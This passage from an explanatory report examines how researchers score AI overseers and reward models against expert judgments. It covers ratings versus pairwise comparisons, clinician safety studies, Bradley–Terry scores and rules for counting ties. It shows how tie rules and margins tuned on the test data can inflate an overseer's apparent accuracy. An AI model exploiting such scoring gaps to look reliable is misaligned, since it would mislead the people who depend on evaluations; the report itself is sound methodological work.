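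Part of the problem was that the model was weak at comparing responses. The researchers asked for each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its preference. Ties made up 47.1% of its comparisons. GPT-4 did somewhat better in a smaller test, with a 50% mismatch. Both models are years old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Workers' written explanations suggest that the two formats could lead people to judge responses by different criteria. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, one of them because it managed "to make a riddle out of it" while the first was boring. The people who gave ratings checked the responses against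 the rules instead, and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2 because the second broke almost all of them.

This looks like a real difference in how people approach the two tasks, but it is one example with three people for each task. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate dense responses higher but favour accuracy when they compare responses. A second example looks more like noise, since both responses were decent, with ratings of 6 and 7, and two of three people preferred the one rated 6.

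### Each format favoured the model trained on it

Bansal and colleagues also found that the format used in an evaluation can determine which of two systems looks better. They trained two *reward models* (models that score responses), one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and the other on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. The reward models act as overseers here, and the test measures how good their picks were.

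Crowd workers judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The win rate is the share of instructions on which a response beat DaVinci-003's, with ties counting half. In the workers' comparisons, the win rate was 33.9% for a randomly chosen Alpaca response, 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks, and 45.1% for the comparison-trained model's picks. The table shows the gains over a random Alpaca response in percentage points.

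| | Picks by the ratings-trained model | Picks by the comparison-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers compared responses | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Workers rated responses | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when workers compared outputs and trailed by 0.7 points when they rated them. The 5.9-point gap may well be real, but the 0.7-point gap is far too small to show that either model was better, since the margin of error on a single win rate is about 4 points. The gap changed by 6.6 points between the two formats, and the margin of error on that change could be as large as 8 points if the four win rates varied independently. Using the same instructions throughout should make the true margin smaller, but the human evidence is still weak.

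The same pattern appeared in several other runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. With a different kind of reward model, for example, the comparison-trained version led by 3.4 points when the judge compared outputs, and the ratings-trained version led by 5.7 points when it rated them. The pattern also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and trained both reward models the same way, so a difference in training method can't be the cause. When they retrained Alpaca itself on the picks, the leads shrank to about one point in each direction.

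These runs are not fully independent, because GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training judgments and also judged the results. If it has biases specific to each format, such as favoring a certain style when rating, the reward model would learn them and the judge would then reward them. Similarly, an overseer trained on a group of experts' comparisons could learn biases specific to how those experts compare, and then score better against their comparisons than against their ratings.

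### Clinicians who gave both judgments

Having the same people give both judgments removes the largest confusion in the 60% figure. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferred, Not Safer*, using data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate AI models' answers to medical questions. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries chose the better of two answers 26,804 times, without knowing which model wrote which. They also gave more than 376,000 ratings on several criteria, from −2 to +2. A +2 means strong performance, 0 means mixed performance, −1 means notable problems, such as content that could mislead or a missing key constraint, and −2 means the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 and −2 as failures.

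They conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier paper by the same group, reached the same conclusion using 18,685 preferences from the same platform, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The most direct test uses 5,168 comparisons with complete data, in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The table separates equal ratings from contradictions, in which the clinician rated the rejected answer higher. The last column excludes equal ratings and shows how often the chosen answer had the higher rating.

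| Criterion | Chosen answer higher | Equal | Chosen answer lower | Higher, leaving out equal ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the middle two columns together. They report that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, and they describe these choices as carrying no positive safety signal. But nearly all of the 46.0% consists of equal ratings, and the published figure does not separate ties between safe answers from ties between dangerous ones. If both answers are perfectly safe and one explains the treatment more clearly, a clinician should choose the clearer one, and this choice would count towards the 46.0%. If both answers are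 dangerous, the choice is much more worrying, because the preference does not show the danger.

When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they considered less harmful 93% of the time. This is strong evidence against the claim that preference is a poor guide to safety, at least for deciding which of two answers is safer. In 80.2% of comparisons, the chosen answer was better on at least one safety criterion.

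The second argument is about what drives the choices. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the differences between the two answers' ratings. One statistical model used the safety ratings, accuracy and harmlessness, and another used length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features. McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for predictions no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.588 for the surface features and 0.551 for the safety ratings. This means the two models gave the clinician's actual choice a typical probability of about 75% and 73%, respectively. Whether an answer refused to help or told the user to seek further care predicted almost nothing.

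The surface features gave a slightly better fit than the safety ratings, and the two carry much of the same information. A model with all the features had a fit of 0.731, far less than the sum of the two separate fits. Adding all the other features raised the fit by 0.18 for the safety ratings and by 0.14 for the surface features. An answer that is accurate and safe also tends to be clear and complete, so it is difficult to tell which quality the clinician was responding to.

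Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning sign may be unsafe. Length is more likely to be a superficial influence, and the preferred answers were longer on average. But a longer answer may also contain more of what the clinician was looking for.

### The most preferred model and its failure rate

The paper's ratings and preferences differ most strikingly when whole models are compared. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came first in the preference ranking, but clinicians rated 18.0% of its answers as failures on harmlessness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second, with a failure rate of 7.2%. The two were nearly level on preference, since their scores imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS-120B over Gemini only about 52% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. A hospital that saw only the ranking would not know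 that GPT-OSS-120B's failure rate was two and a half times Gemini's.

The models did not answer the same cases, which makes their failure rates hard to compare. Clinicians in different specialties chose which models to test, and failures were much more common in some specialties than in others. In obstetrics and similar reproductive health cases, 3.6% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 89.9% for electrocardiograms, where the model has to read a tracing of the heart's activity.

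Hard cases lower a model's ratings but not necessarily its win rate in comparisons, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same case. Suppose model P gets only hard cases and fails on 30% of them, while its rivals fail on 50% of the same cases. Model Q gets only easy cases and fails on 5%, while its rivals fail on 2%. If clinicians always chose the safer answer, P would tend to win its comparisons and Q would tend to lose, even though P's failure rate is six times as high. Preferences and failure rates can therefore give opposite rankings of two models even when no clinician prefers a more harmful answer.

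The effect of the cases is visible in the results. Five of the 12 models in the main table also received cases with images. Their failure rates on accuracy ranged from 26% to 42%, compared with 0% to 18% for the other seven. Neither GPT-OSS-120B nor Gemini 2.5 Flash received image cases, so images can't explain the gap between those two, but differences in the written cases might. Elhassan and colleagues warn that the table is not a direct comparison between models.

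Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. A chart gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the failure rate on harmlessness, but the figures in the main table give about −0.06. With only 12 models, a correlation that close to zero is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. In another table, the failure rate on harmlessness is 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. Both are higher than the rate for any model in the main table, which would be impossible if the two tables covered the same ratings. The comparisons in which one clinician gave both judgments are therefore better evidence than the rankings of models.

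### Judgments given together are not independent

Those comparisons also have a weakness, because a clinician's first judgment may influence the second. A clinician who already prefers one answer may rate it higher on everything, and one who has just rated an answer higher may feel obliged to choose it. The paper doesn't state which judgment came first, but in either order the 4.0% rate of contradiction could be lower than it would be if clinicians had given the ratings and preferences on different days.

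The results for the four criteria in the table are similar, which fits this suspicion. On each criterion, the chosen answer was rated higher in 93% to 97% of the cases where the ratings differed. But good answers may also be good in most respects. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on all the other criteria.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of AI speech in Indian languages, shows a partial remedy. Listeners heard two recordings and submitted an overall preference, which the system locked before showing them the form for judging the same recordings on six specific qualities. This kept the detailed questions from influencing the overall preference, but the preference could still influence the answers to the detailed questions, although the paper describes these as independent.

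The same issue can arise with AI overseers. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge for cases from MOOVE. The judge picks an overall winner or declares a tie, and also rates the answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. If its ratings match its choices, it may have assessed the answers consistently, or it may have picked a winner first and then chosen ratings to fit.

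The two main studies therefore err in opposite directions. Bansal and colleagues used different people for the two formats, which adds disagreement unrelated to format. Elhassan and colleagues had the same clinicians make both judgments of a pair, which probably hides some disagreement. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one in 66% of pairs in the first study and, for harmlessness, 93% in the second. The studies also differ in the people, the material and the question asked, so the effect of format may not lie between these two figures. A better experiment would have the same experts rate and compare the same outputs several days apart, and repeat each format to measure how consistent each expert is.

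*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* comes close to this design. Its experts rated all the paintings first, rested for two days, and then compared them. The experts agreed with one another more in their direct comparisons than in preferences derived from their ratings (0.373 against 0.306, corrected for chance), so converted ratings are a noisier substitute for direct comparisons. These figures don't show whether each expert's ratings agreed with that expert's own comparisons.

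An overseer's score can depend heavily on how researchers count equal ratings. An overseer that reproduced the clinicians' harmlessness ratings exactly would put the answer the same clinicians preferred first in 54% of pairs, rate the answers equal in 42%, and put the other answer first in 4%. Its pair accuracy would be 54% if equal ratings count as errors, 75% if they earn half a point, and 93% if researchers leave those pairs out.

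## How does the Bradley–Terry model turn comparisons into scores?

The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a score and assumes that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Researchers use it to combine many comparisons, some of them contradictory, into one ranking with measured gaps between outputs. The scores look like absolute ratings, but they show only how far apart the outputs for a task are, in units that depend on how consistently experts choose. They don't show whether any of the outputs is good.

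Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who developed it for chess in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### From wins to scores

If outputs i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The odds that i beats j are exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), so a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, means odds of three to one. The basic model has no ties, but extensions allow them.

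Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the experts' choices most probable. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each choice, and the product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j) over all ordered pairs.

Suppose experts prefer A to B in three of four comparisons, and B to C in three of four. If p is the probability that A beats B and q is the probability that B beats C, the likelihood is p³(1 − p) × q³(1 − q). The first factor is 0.063 when p is 0.5, 0.105 when p is 0.75 and 0.073 when p is 0.9. The likelihood is highest when p and q are both 0.75. The gap between A and B, and between B and C, is therefore ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, so the scores could be 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.10 for C.

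The model also predicts how A would do against C. The gaps add up to 2 ln 3, so the odds multiply to nine to one, and A should win 90% of the time. No expert has compared A with C, so this figure depends entirely on the model's assumption. We can't test that assumption with the two observed win rates, because we can always choose two gaps that match them.

With more outputs there is usually no simple formula for the scores, so a computer finds them by trial and adjustment. It compares each output's actual number of wins with the number predicted by the current scores. It then raises the scores of outputs that won more than predicted and lowers the scores of those that won fewer. At the maximum, the actual and predicted wins match for every output, which Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion. In the example, both numbers are 3 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C.

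### Scores have no zero point

Adding the same constant c to every score changes none of the model's predictions, because the gap between i and j becomes (sᵢ + c) − (sⱼ + c), which equals sᵢ − sⱼ. The likelihood does not change either, so scores of 101.10, 100 and 98.90 fit the example exactly as well as 1.10, 0 and −1.10, and more comparisons would not help to choose between them.

Researchers set the zero point by convention, commonly by making the scores add up to zero or by setting one chosen output's score to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). A score of zero then means "average for this set" or "as good as the chosen output", not "acceptable".

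### Scores from different tasks

In free-form work, experts normally compare outputs only with others made for the same task, so each task's scores include their own unknown constant. Adding 5 to every score in one task and subtracting 2 from every score in another leaves the gaps within each task unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. A legal memo with a score of 1.10 may therefore be worse than a memo from another task with a score of −1.10.

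Pooling scores across tasks can make a good overseer look bad. Suppose two tasks have three outputs each, and the fitted scores in both are 1.10, 0 and −1.10. An overseer rates the outputs 7, 6 and 5 in the first task and 3, 2 and 1 in the second. Within each task, its ratings correlate perfectly with the fitted scores, but if researchers pool all six outputs, the correlation drops to 0.38. The overseer may be right that the first task's outputs are better, but both sets have the same average fitted score because the convention centres each on zero. Researchers should calculate the correlation within each task and then average the results.

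The problem goes away if researchers fit one score per AI *system*, because the same systems answer many tasks and each score then draws on many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a chatbot ranking with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each model appears in about 26,000 of them on average. In reward model training data, by contrast, each response typically appears in only one comparison.

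Each system's score summarises its performance over the whole mix of tasks. It can't show which of two memos is better, and it can hide that a system wins on legal memos and loses on code. That may be acceptable when the goal is to rank systems, but an overseer that has to accept or reject single outputs needs a reference for each output.

Reward models instead calculate each response's score from its text, using one function for all tasks, so they can score responses that nobody has compared. Fang and colleagues' claim that separate tasks are then not a problem holds for predicting which of two responses to a task people will prefer. But adding a task-specific constant to the function's scores would still leave the likelihood unchanged, so any comparability across tasks comes from the form of the function and how it was trained, not from the experts' judgments.

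Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in limiting comparisons to a single task. If experts also compared outputs from different tasks, their answers would set the constants relative to one another. But the experts would have to decide, for example, whether a contract memo does its job better than a tax memo, which may be harder than choosing between two contract memos.

### When experts have made few comparisons

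Expert comparisons are expensive, and with only a few of them the fit can fail even within one task. If experts compare A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the comparisons are *disconnected*. Each pair's scores can then be shifted by a separate constant, so the comparisons don't determine the gap between A and C.

A fit can fail even when the comparisons are connected. Suppose A beats B in all four of their comparisons. The likelihood is p⁴, where p is the modeled probability that A beats B. This is 0.60 at a score gap of 2, 0.93 at a gap of 4 and 0.99 at a gap of 6. It keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. This happens often in small datasets. Even if experts would choose A only 75% of the time, A has a 32% chance of winning all four comparisons. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that two outputs that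 win every comparison both get infinite scores, so their scores can't distinguish them.

Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. Each group must contain an output that beat at least one output in the other group, however the outputs are divided in two. Perfectly consistent experts fail this condition because, if all their choices follow one ranking, the top output never loses. The model measures the gaps between outputs by how often experts go against the ranking, so it can't measure them if experts never do.

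Some researchers drop the items that prevent the model from fitting. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, left three of 66 monkeys out of a dominance dataset for this reason. In a test of overseers, this could remove the best and worst outputs, which an overseer most needs to recognise.

A better solution is a *prior*, an assumption about plausible scores that keeps them from becoming extreme. Newman's version is equivalent to adding two imaginary comparisons for each output, one won and one lost, against an average output with a score of zero. If A beats B four times out of four, the gap between their scores is then about 2.0 instead of infinite, and the model predicts that A wins 88% of the time.

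The prior also changes the scores when the model could fit the data without it. In the example with A, B and C, it shrinks each gap from ln 3 to ln 2, and the predicted chance that A beats C drops from 90% to 80%. With 400 comparisons per pair, the change would be negligible. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, tested proposed priors against four requirements, such as treating all competitors alike, and found two families of priors that met all four. Each family has a setting that controls how strongly the prior pulls scores together. Researchers with few comparisons should check whether their conclusions hold under a different setting.

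Newman notes that the prior also removes the free constant, but it does so by assumption. If researchers fit several tasks this way, the scores appear to share a scale only because the prior gives every task the same imaginary average output.

Another option is to use each expert's answers to other questions. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a mental healthcare dataset annotated by clinicians, adds parameters for each annotator to the model. The model estimates these from the annotator's answers to all the questions, which makes the scores for any one question less sensitive to a few judgments.

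### What a gap in scores means

A gap of 1.10 means that experts choose the higher-scoring output 75% of the time, but not that it is better by any particular amount. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two by writing the probability as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/q)),

where r is an output's quality and q is the amount of random variation in the judgments. Doubling both the quality difference and q leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore reveal only the ratio of the two, and a Bradley–Terry gap is that ratio.

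Suppose two memos are identical except that one misspells the client's name. Nearly every expert will choose the correct one, so the gap between the memos' scores will be large even though they are almost equally useful. If one of two research plans is far more valuable but experts find it hard to tell which, their choices will be close to even and the gap will be small.

The random variation can come from differences between experts as well as from inconsistency within each one. Sun and colleagues derive the model by assuming that every annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, so the result depends on who happens to answer. Hamilton and colleagues describe an older account, going back to Thurstone, in which people perceive each item's strength with random error. If the experts' answers show a 75% preference for A, the fitted scores are the same whether every expert wavers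 between A and B or three quarters of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

Gaps from different panels are not directly comparable either. If specialists choose A over B 90% of the time and generalists do so 75% of the time, the gap is 2.20 for the specialists and 1.10 for the generalists. The gaps differ even though the outputs are the same and the two panels may agree about how much better A is.

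A good fit also doesn't show that the scores measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters with limited attention who partly rely on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly, even when it leads raters to prefer the worse output.

### Raw preferences or fitted scores

Researchers can score an overseer against the experts' recorded choices or against the scores fitted to them. In the example, an overseer that ranks A above B and B above C agrees with six of the eight recorded choices, so its pair accuracy is 75%. Its pair accuracy against the fitted scores is 100%, because it orders all three pairs as the scores do.

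The raw figure doesn't account for the experts' own inconsistency. No fixed ranking of A, B and C could match more than six of their eight choices, so 75% is the highest possible score here. The raw figure also doesn't cover A against C, which no expert compared, and it gives more weight to the pairs that experts compared more often.

The fitted figure doesn't show how much the experts disagreed or how little evidence there is for their order. If experts choose A over B 75% of the time in the long run, four comparisons will put B ahead 5% of the time and leave the two level 21% of the time. When B is ahead, an overseer that correctly preferred A would lose credit, and the fitted order would not reveal the mistake.

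Fitted scores allow researchers to penalise an overseer more for reversing A and C than for reversing A and B. This addresses Brocai and Becker's complaint that agreement figures give too much weight to close pairs. But the penalty depends on how consistently experts chose, so an overseer could be penalised more for missing the misspelt name than for choosing the wrong research plan.

The fit can also misrepresent what experts prefer. Suppose that, over many comparisons, experts choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No set of scores can reproduce all three rates. If experts compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.34, 0 and −0.34. Scores also can't reproduce preferences that go in a circle.

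| Pair | Experts' choices | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 75% | 58% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| A over C | 50% | 67% |

The fitted model matches each output's total number of wins but predicts the wrong win rate for every pair. Of the three pairs, it predicts the clearest preference between A and C, although experts are evenly split on that pair. The fitted scores would therefore mark an overseer wrong for preferring C to A, even though half of the experts' choices support that preference.

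Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the model is false, fitting it to ever more data leads to its closest approximation of the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the researchers chose. For the same expert preferences, the gap between A's and C's scores is 2.20 if experts never compare A with C, but 0.69 if they compare all three pairs equally often.

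Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true preferences. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probability for each pair fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. When they didn't, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the scores came steadily closer to the best-fitting ones. Scores that have stopped changing can therefore still give poor predictions for particular pairs.

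Comparing the predicted and observed preference rates for each pair would expose this kind of error, provided that experts have judged each pair often enough. The error can occur because the model uses few numbers to describe many rates. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, each with its own preference rate, but the model has only nine gaps between adjacent scores to describe them all.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model is appropriate when, for a given task, the winning and losing outputs arise independently of each other. Editing one output to make the other breaks that independence, so they suggest being especially careful when the better output is an edited version of the worse one. Tests such as *Tampered ML*, which plants flaws in sound research proposals, also create their pairs by editing. Raw pair accuracy is the safer measure for these tests, and with only one sound and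 one flawed version of each proposal, a fitted score would add nothing to it.

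## How should ties be recorded and counted?

Experts should be allowed to declare a tie and, ideally, explain why, because a forced choice hides the difference between a clear preference and an arbitrary pick. Ties are harder to count, because the same verdicts can give an agreement rate of 77% or 90% depending on the counting rule. Under some rules, an overseer that calls every pair equal scores higher than one that never puts a pair in the wrong order.

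### What a tie can mean

Suppose a lawyer compares two memos and says neither is better. They may be equally good, or one may be better by too little for her to notice. One may be more thorough and the other clearer, with no obvious way to weigh thoroughness against clarity. Or which memo is better may depend on a point of tax law she doesn't know.

If an overseer then prefers one of the memos, it has invented a difference only if the memos really are equal. If the difference was too small for the lawyer to see, or depends on the tax law, the overseer may be right and she can't confirm it. If the memos have offsetting strengths, either choice may be reasonable. (Experts may also call two outputs equal because both are unusable, which is a separate problem.)

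Ratings produce the same mixture of ties. For the English-to-German data in *Ties Matter*, expert translators scored translations by marking errors, and 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal scores. In three quarters of those ties, neither translation contained an error. In the rest, the errors added up to the same score, which can happen when one translation has one serious error and the other has several minor ones.

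### What a forced choice erases

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges by several priorities at once. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is *indifferent*, as when a runaway trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and close together, the person is in *conflict*, as when the trolley must hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

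Suppose the evidence for the two options is 0.05 and 0.01 in one pair, and 0.44 and 0.40 in another. With the thresholds that Flanigan and Si use in one of their simulations, the person is indifferent about the first pair and conflicted about the second. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.04 in both pairs. At the noise level in their simulations, it predicts a 60% chance of choosing the favoured option in either pair, so forced choices could not distinguish indifference from conflict.

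Real people show this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In 18 of the interviews, the participant hedged, went back and forth or otherwise showed indecision on at least one of three choices.

They then simulated people who, when undecided, flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the option most like themselves. When an algorithm treated these forced answers as real preferences, its estimates of the priorities' importance were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the available value, but its worst single decisions lost 17% to 39%.

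Allowing people to report indecision helped a lot. The table shows the error in the learned priorities after 100 questions, at one medium level of indecision. The largest possible error is 2.

| How the algorithm handled indecision | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Used reports of indecision | 0.014 |
| Forced choices, with people answering exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes | 0.16 |
| Threw indecisive answers away | 0.34 |

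A single "can't decide" button did nearly as well as separate options for indifference and conflict. But these results come from simulations, and real people might press the button to save effort. The algorithm also chose its own questions, which may have made the reports of indecision unusually useful. Forced choices did better at the most extreme level of indecision, but only because the simulated people kept answering in line with the model's assumptions.

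### How much the counting rule matters

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a 2026 study from the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues had experts rank AI-written research reports three at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of pairs when one expert's tie and the other's preference counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit.

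The second figure, 82.9%, is too high to be consistent with the first. Even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would recover only half of the missing 45 points, giving 77.5%. The 82.9% may instead reflect full credit for disagreements that involve a tie. In that case, the experts chose opposite reports in only 17% of pairs, and half credit would give about 69%.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives enough detail to try several rules for counting ties on the same verdicts. The study used an AI judge to compare responses and test whether safety training makes AI models less helpful in some languages than in others. To check the judge, native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, one per language, each judged about 100 of the same pairs. Over all 292 pairs, the judge and the annotators chose the same winner 178 times and opposite winners 20 times.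 Both declared a tie on 47 pairs, and on the other 47 only one of them did.

| Counting rule | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| A tie against a choice is a disagreement | 77% |
| A tie against a choice earns half credit | 85% |
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 90% |

By language, agreement without ties ranged from 88% to 93%. With ties included, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.63 to 0.66.

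Of the 67 disagreements, 47 are about whether the pair is tied and 20 are about which response is better. Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement is confined to where a tie ends and a preference begins therefore holds only for the 47. An annotator who declares a tie hasn't given a direction, so the two sides don't agree on the direction in those 47 cases, as the paper says they do. When at least one side called a pair equal, the other did so only half the time. Each language had only one annotator, so we can't tell whether two people would have agreed more often.

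### Ties in the Bradley–Terry model

Flanigan and Si name two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). Rao and Kupper's model has a threshold, η, that a perceived difference must exceed before the expert names a winner. The probability that output i beats output j becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ − η))).

Swapping the scores gives the probability that j beats i, and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie. With η = 0, this is the basic model. Davidson's model instead gives ties their own weight, a constant times the geometric mean of exp(sᵢ) and exp(sⱼ). This keeps the odds of a win against a loss the same as in the basic model.

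The table shows each model's predictions for the better output, assuming equally good outputs tie a third of the time (η = ln 2 for Rao and Kupper, and a constant of 1 for Davidson).

| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1.10 | 60% / 26% / 14% | 52% / 30% / 17% |
| 2.20 | 82% / 13% / 5% | 69% / 23% / 8% |

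Ties can make the scores easier to estimate. Suppose A beats B three times and ties once. If researchers drop the tie, A has won every comparison and the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. Davidson's model in effect counts a tie as half a win for each output. With its constant fixed at 1, the gap is about 3.0.

But both models treat every tie as a sign that the outputs are close in quality. If a panel of lawyers can't judge tax questions and calls most tax memos equal, the fitted scores will put good and bad memos close together, because the models don't distinguish ties caused by a lack of knowledge from ties between similar memos.

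### Overseers that never tie

An overseer that gives fine-grained scores almost never gives two outputs the same score. *Ties Matter* compared expert translators with automatic metrics, programs that score translations, across three language pairs. The experts' scores tied in 42% to 53% of translation comparisons, while two leading metrics' scores tied in 0.1% to 1.3%. If a metric has to match the experts' verdict exactly, it is marked wrong on nearly every comparison the experts scored as a tie.

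The effect can make a useless overseer score higher than an excellent one. Suppose experts call 53% of pairs equal, as in the English-to-German data. One hypothetical overseer calls every pair equal. Another never declares a tie and correctly orders every pair on which the experts have a preference.

| Counting rule | Always ties | Never ties, always orders correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verdict must match exactly | 53% | 47% |
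| A tie against a choice earns half credit | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| Leave out expert ties, count the overseer's ties as wrong | 0% | 100% |

The rule in the last row ranks these two correctly, but it encourages guessing. An overseer that can't decide will score better on average by flipping a coin, since a guess is right half the time and a tie is never counted as correct. An annual machine translation workshop used a statistic of this kind for years. *Ties Matter* reports that breaking one metric's ties at random would have raised its correlation with the experts from −0.46 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information.

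### Setting a tie margin

A *tie margin* is the difference below which two of an overseer's scores count as equal. With a margin of 0.3, for example, ratings of 6.0 and 6.2 tie. To find the margin, *Ties Matter* tries every difference between two scores in the data and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy, counting a tie as correct when the expert reference also has a tie.

This makes the comparison fairer to fine-grained metrics, but it also helps bad metrics. In English to German, the best metric scored 60.5% with its best margin. A dummy metric that rated every pair equal scored 53.4%, and so did a real metric whose scores had a slightly negative correlation with the experts'. With a wide enough margin, any overseer would rate every pair equal, so a score in the fifties would mean very little here.

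Choosing the margin on the same pairs used for the final score also inflates the overseer's score. The chosen margin can't do worse on those pairs than no margin, but it may do worse on new ones. *Ties Matter* tested this with one metric, BLEURT-20, by choosing the margin on one year's data and applying it to another's. In English to German, accuracy changed by only about 2% of its value. In Chinese to English, the margin didn't generalize, probably because expert ties rose from 23% of pairs in one year to 41% in the next.

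*Ties Matter* nevertheless defends tuning on the test data, arguing that the comparison between metrics is fair because each gets its own best margin. That is a reasonable defence for ranking overseers against one another, but it doesn't justify comparing a tuned overseer's agreement rate with the rate at which experts agree among themselves, because the experts get no such tuning.

Hwang and colleagues set the margin so that their AI judge tied about as often as the experts did, without considering whether it tied on the same pairs. They set it on the data being scored, which can still favour the overseer, but much less than choosing the margin that gives the highest accuracy. Researchers can remove the remaining advantage by setting the margin on separate pairs, as long as experts tie about as often on those pairs as on the test pairs.

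*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes a way to score translation metrics based on the correlation between differences in scores, and tests it with "sentinel" metrics that are given only part of the information they need. One sentinel gets the original text but not the translation, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. A sound scoring method should rank it near the bottom. Researchers could also test a tie rule this way, by adding an overseer that isn't shown the outputs.

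### Should researchers throw ties away?

Discarding ties is defensible. If two outputs are equally good, an overseer that has to pick one isn't wrong to pick either. Some organisers of the translation workshop left out expert ties because they didn't want to penalise a metric for scoring tied outputs slightly differently. Others kept only pairs with a large gap in the human ratings, because the ratings were crowd-sourced and too unreliable to order close pairs.

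The main argument for counting ties is that they show where an overseer reports differences that experts did not find. In an example from *Ties Matter*, experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four translations that the experts rated the same. If the pairs that the experts tied are left out, the second metric gets all nine remaining pairs right and the first gets only eight. An overseer like the second metric would be a poor judge of whether a revision had improved anything.

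Discarding ties also changes which pairs count. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, English had the highest agreement without ties, at 93%, but it also lost the most pairs, 41 of 98. Korean had the lowest agreement, at 88%, and lost 24 of 98. With ties included, agreement was 78% for English and 77% for Korean.

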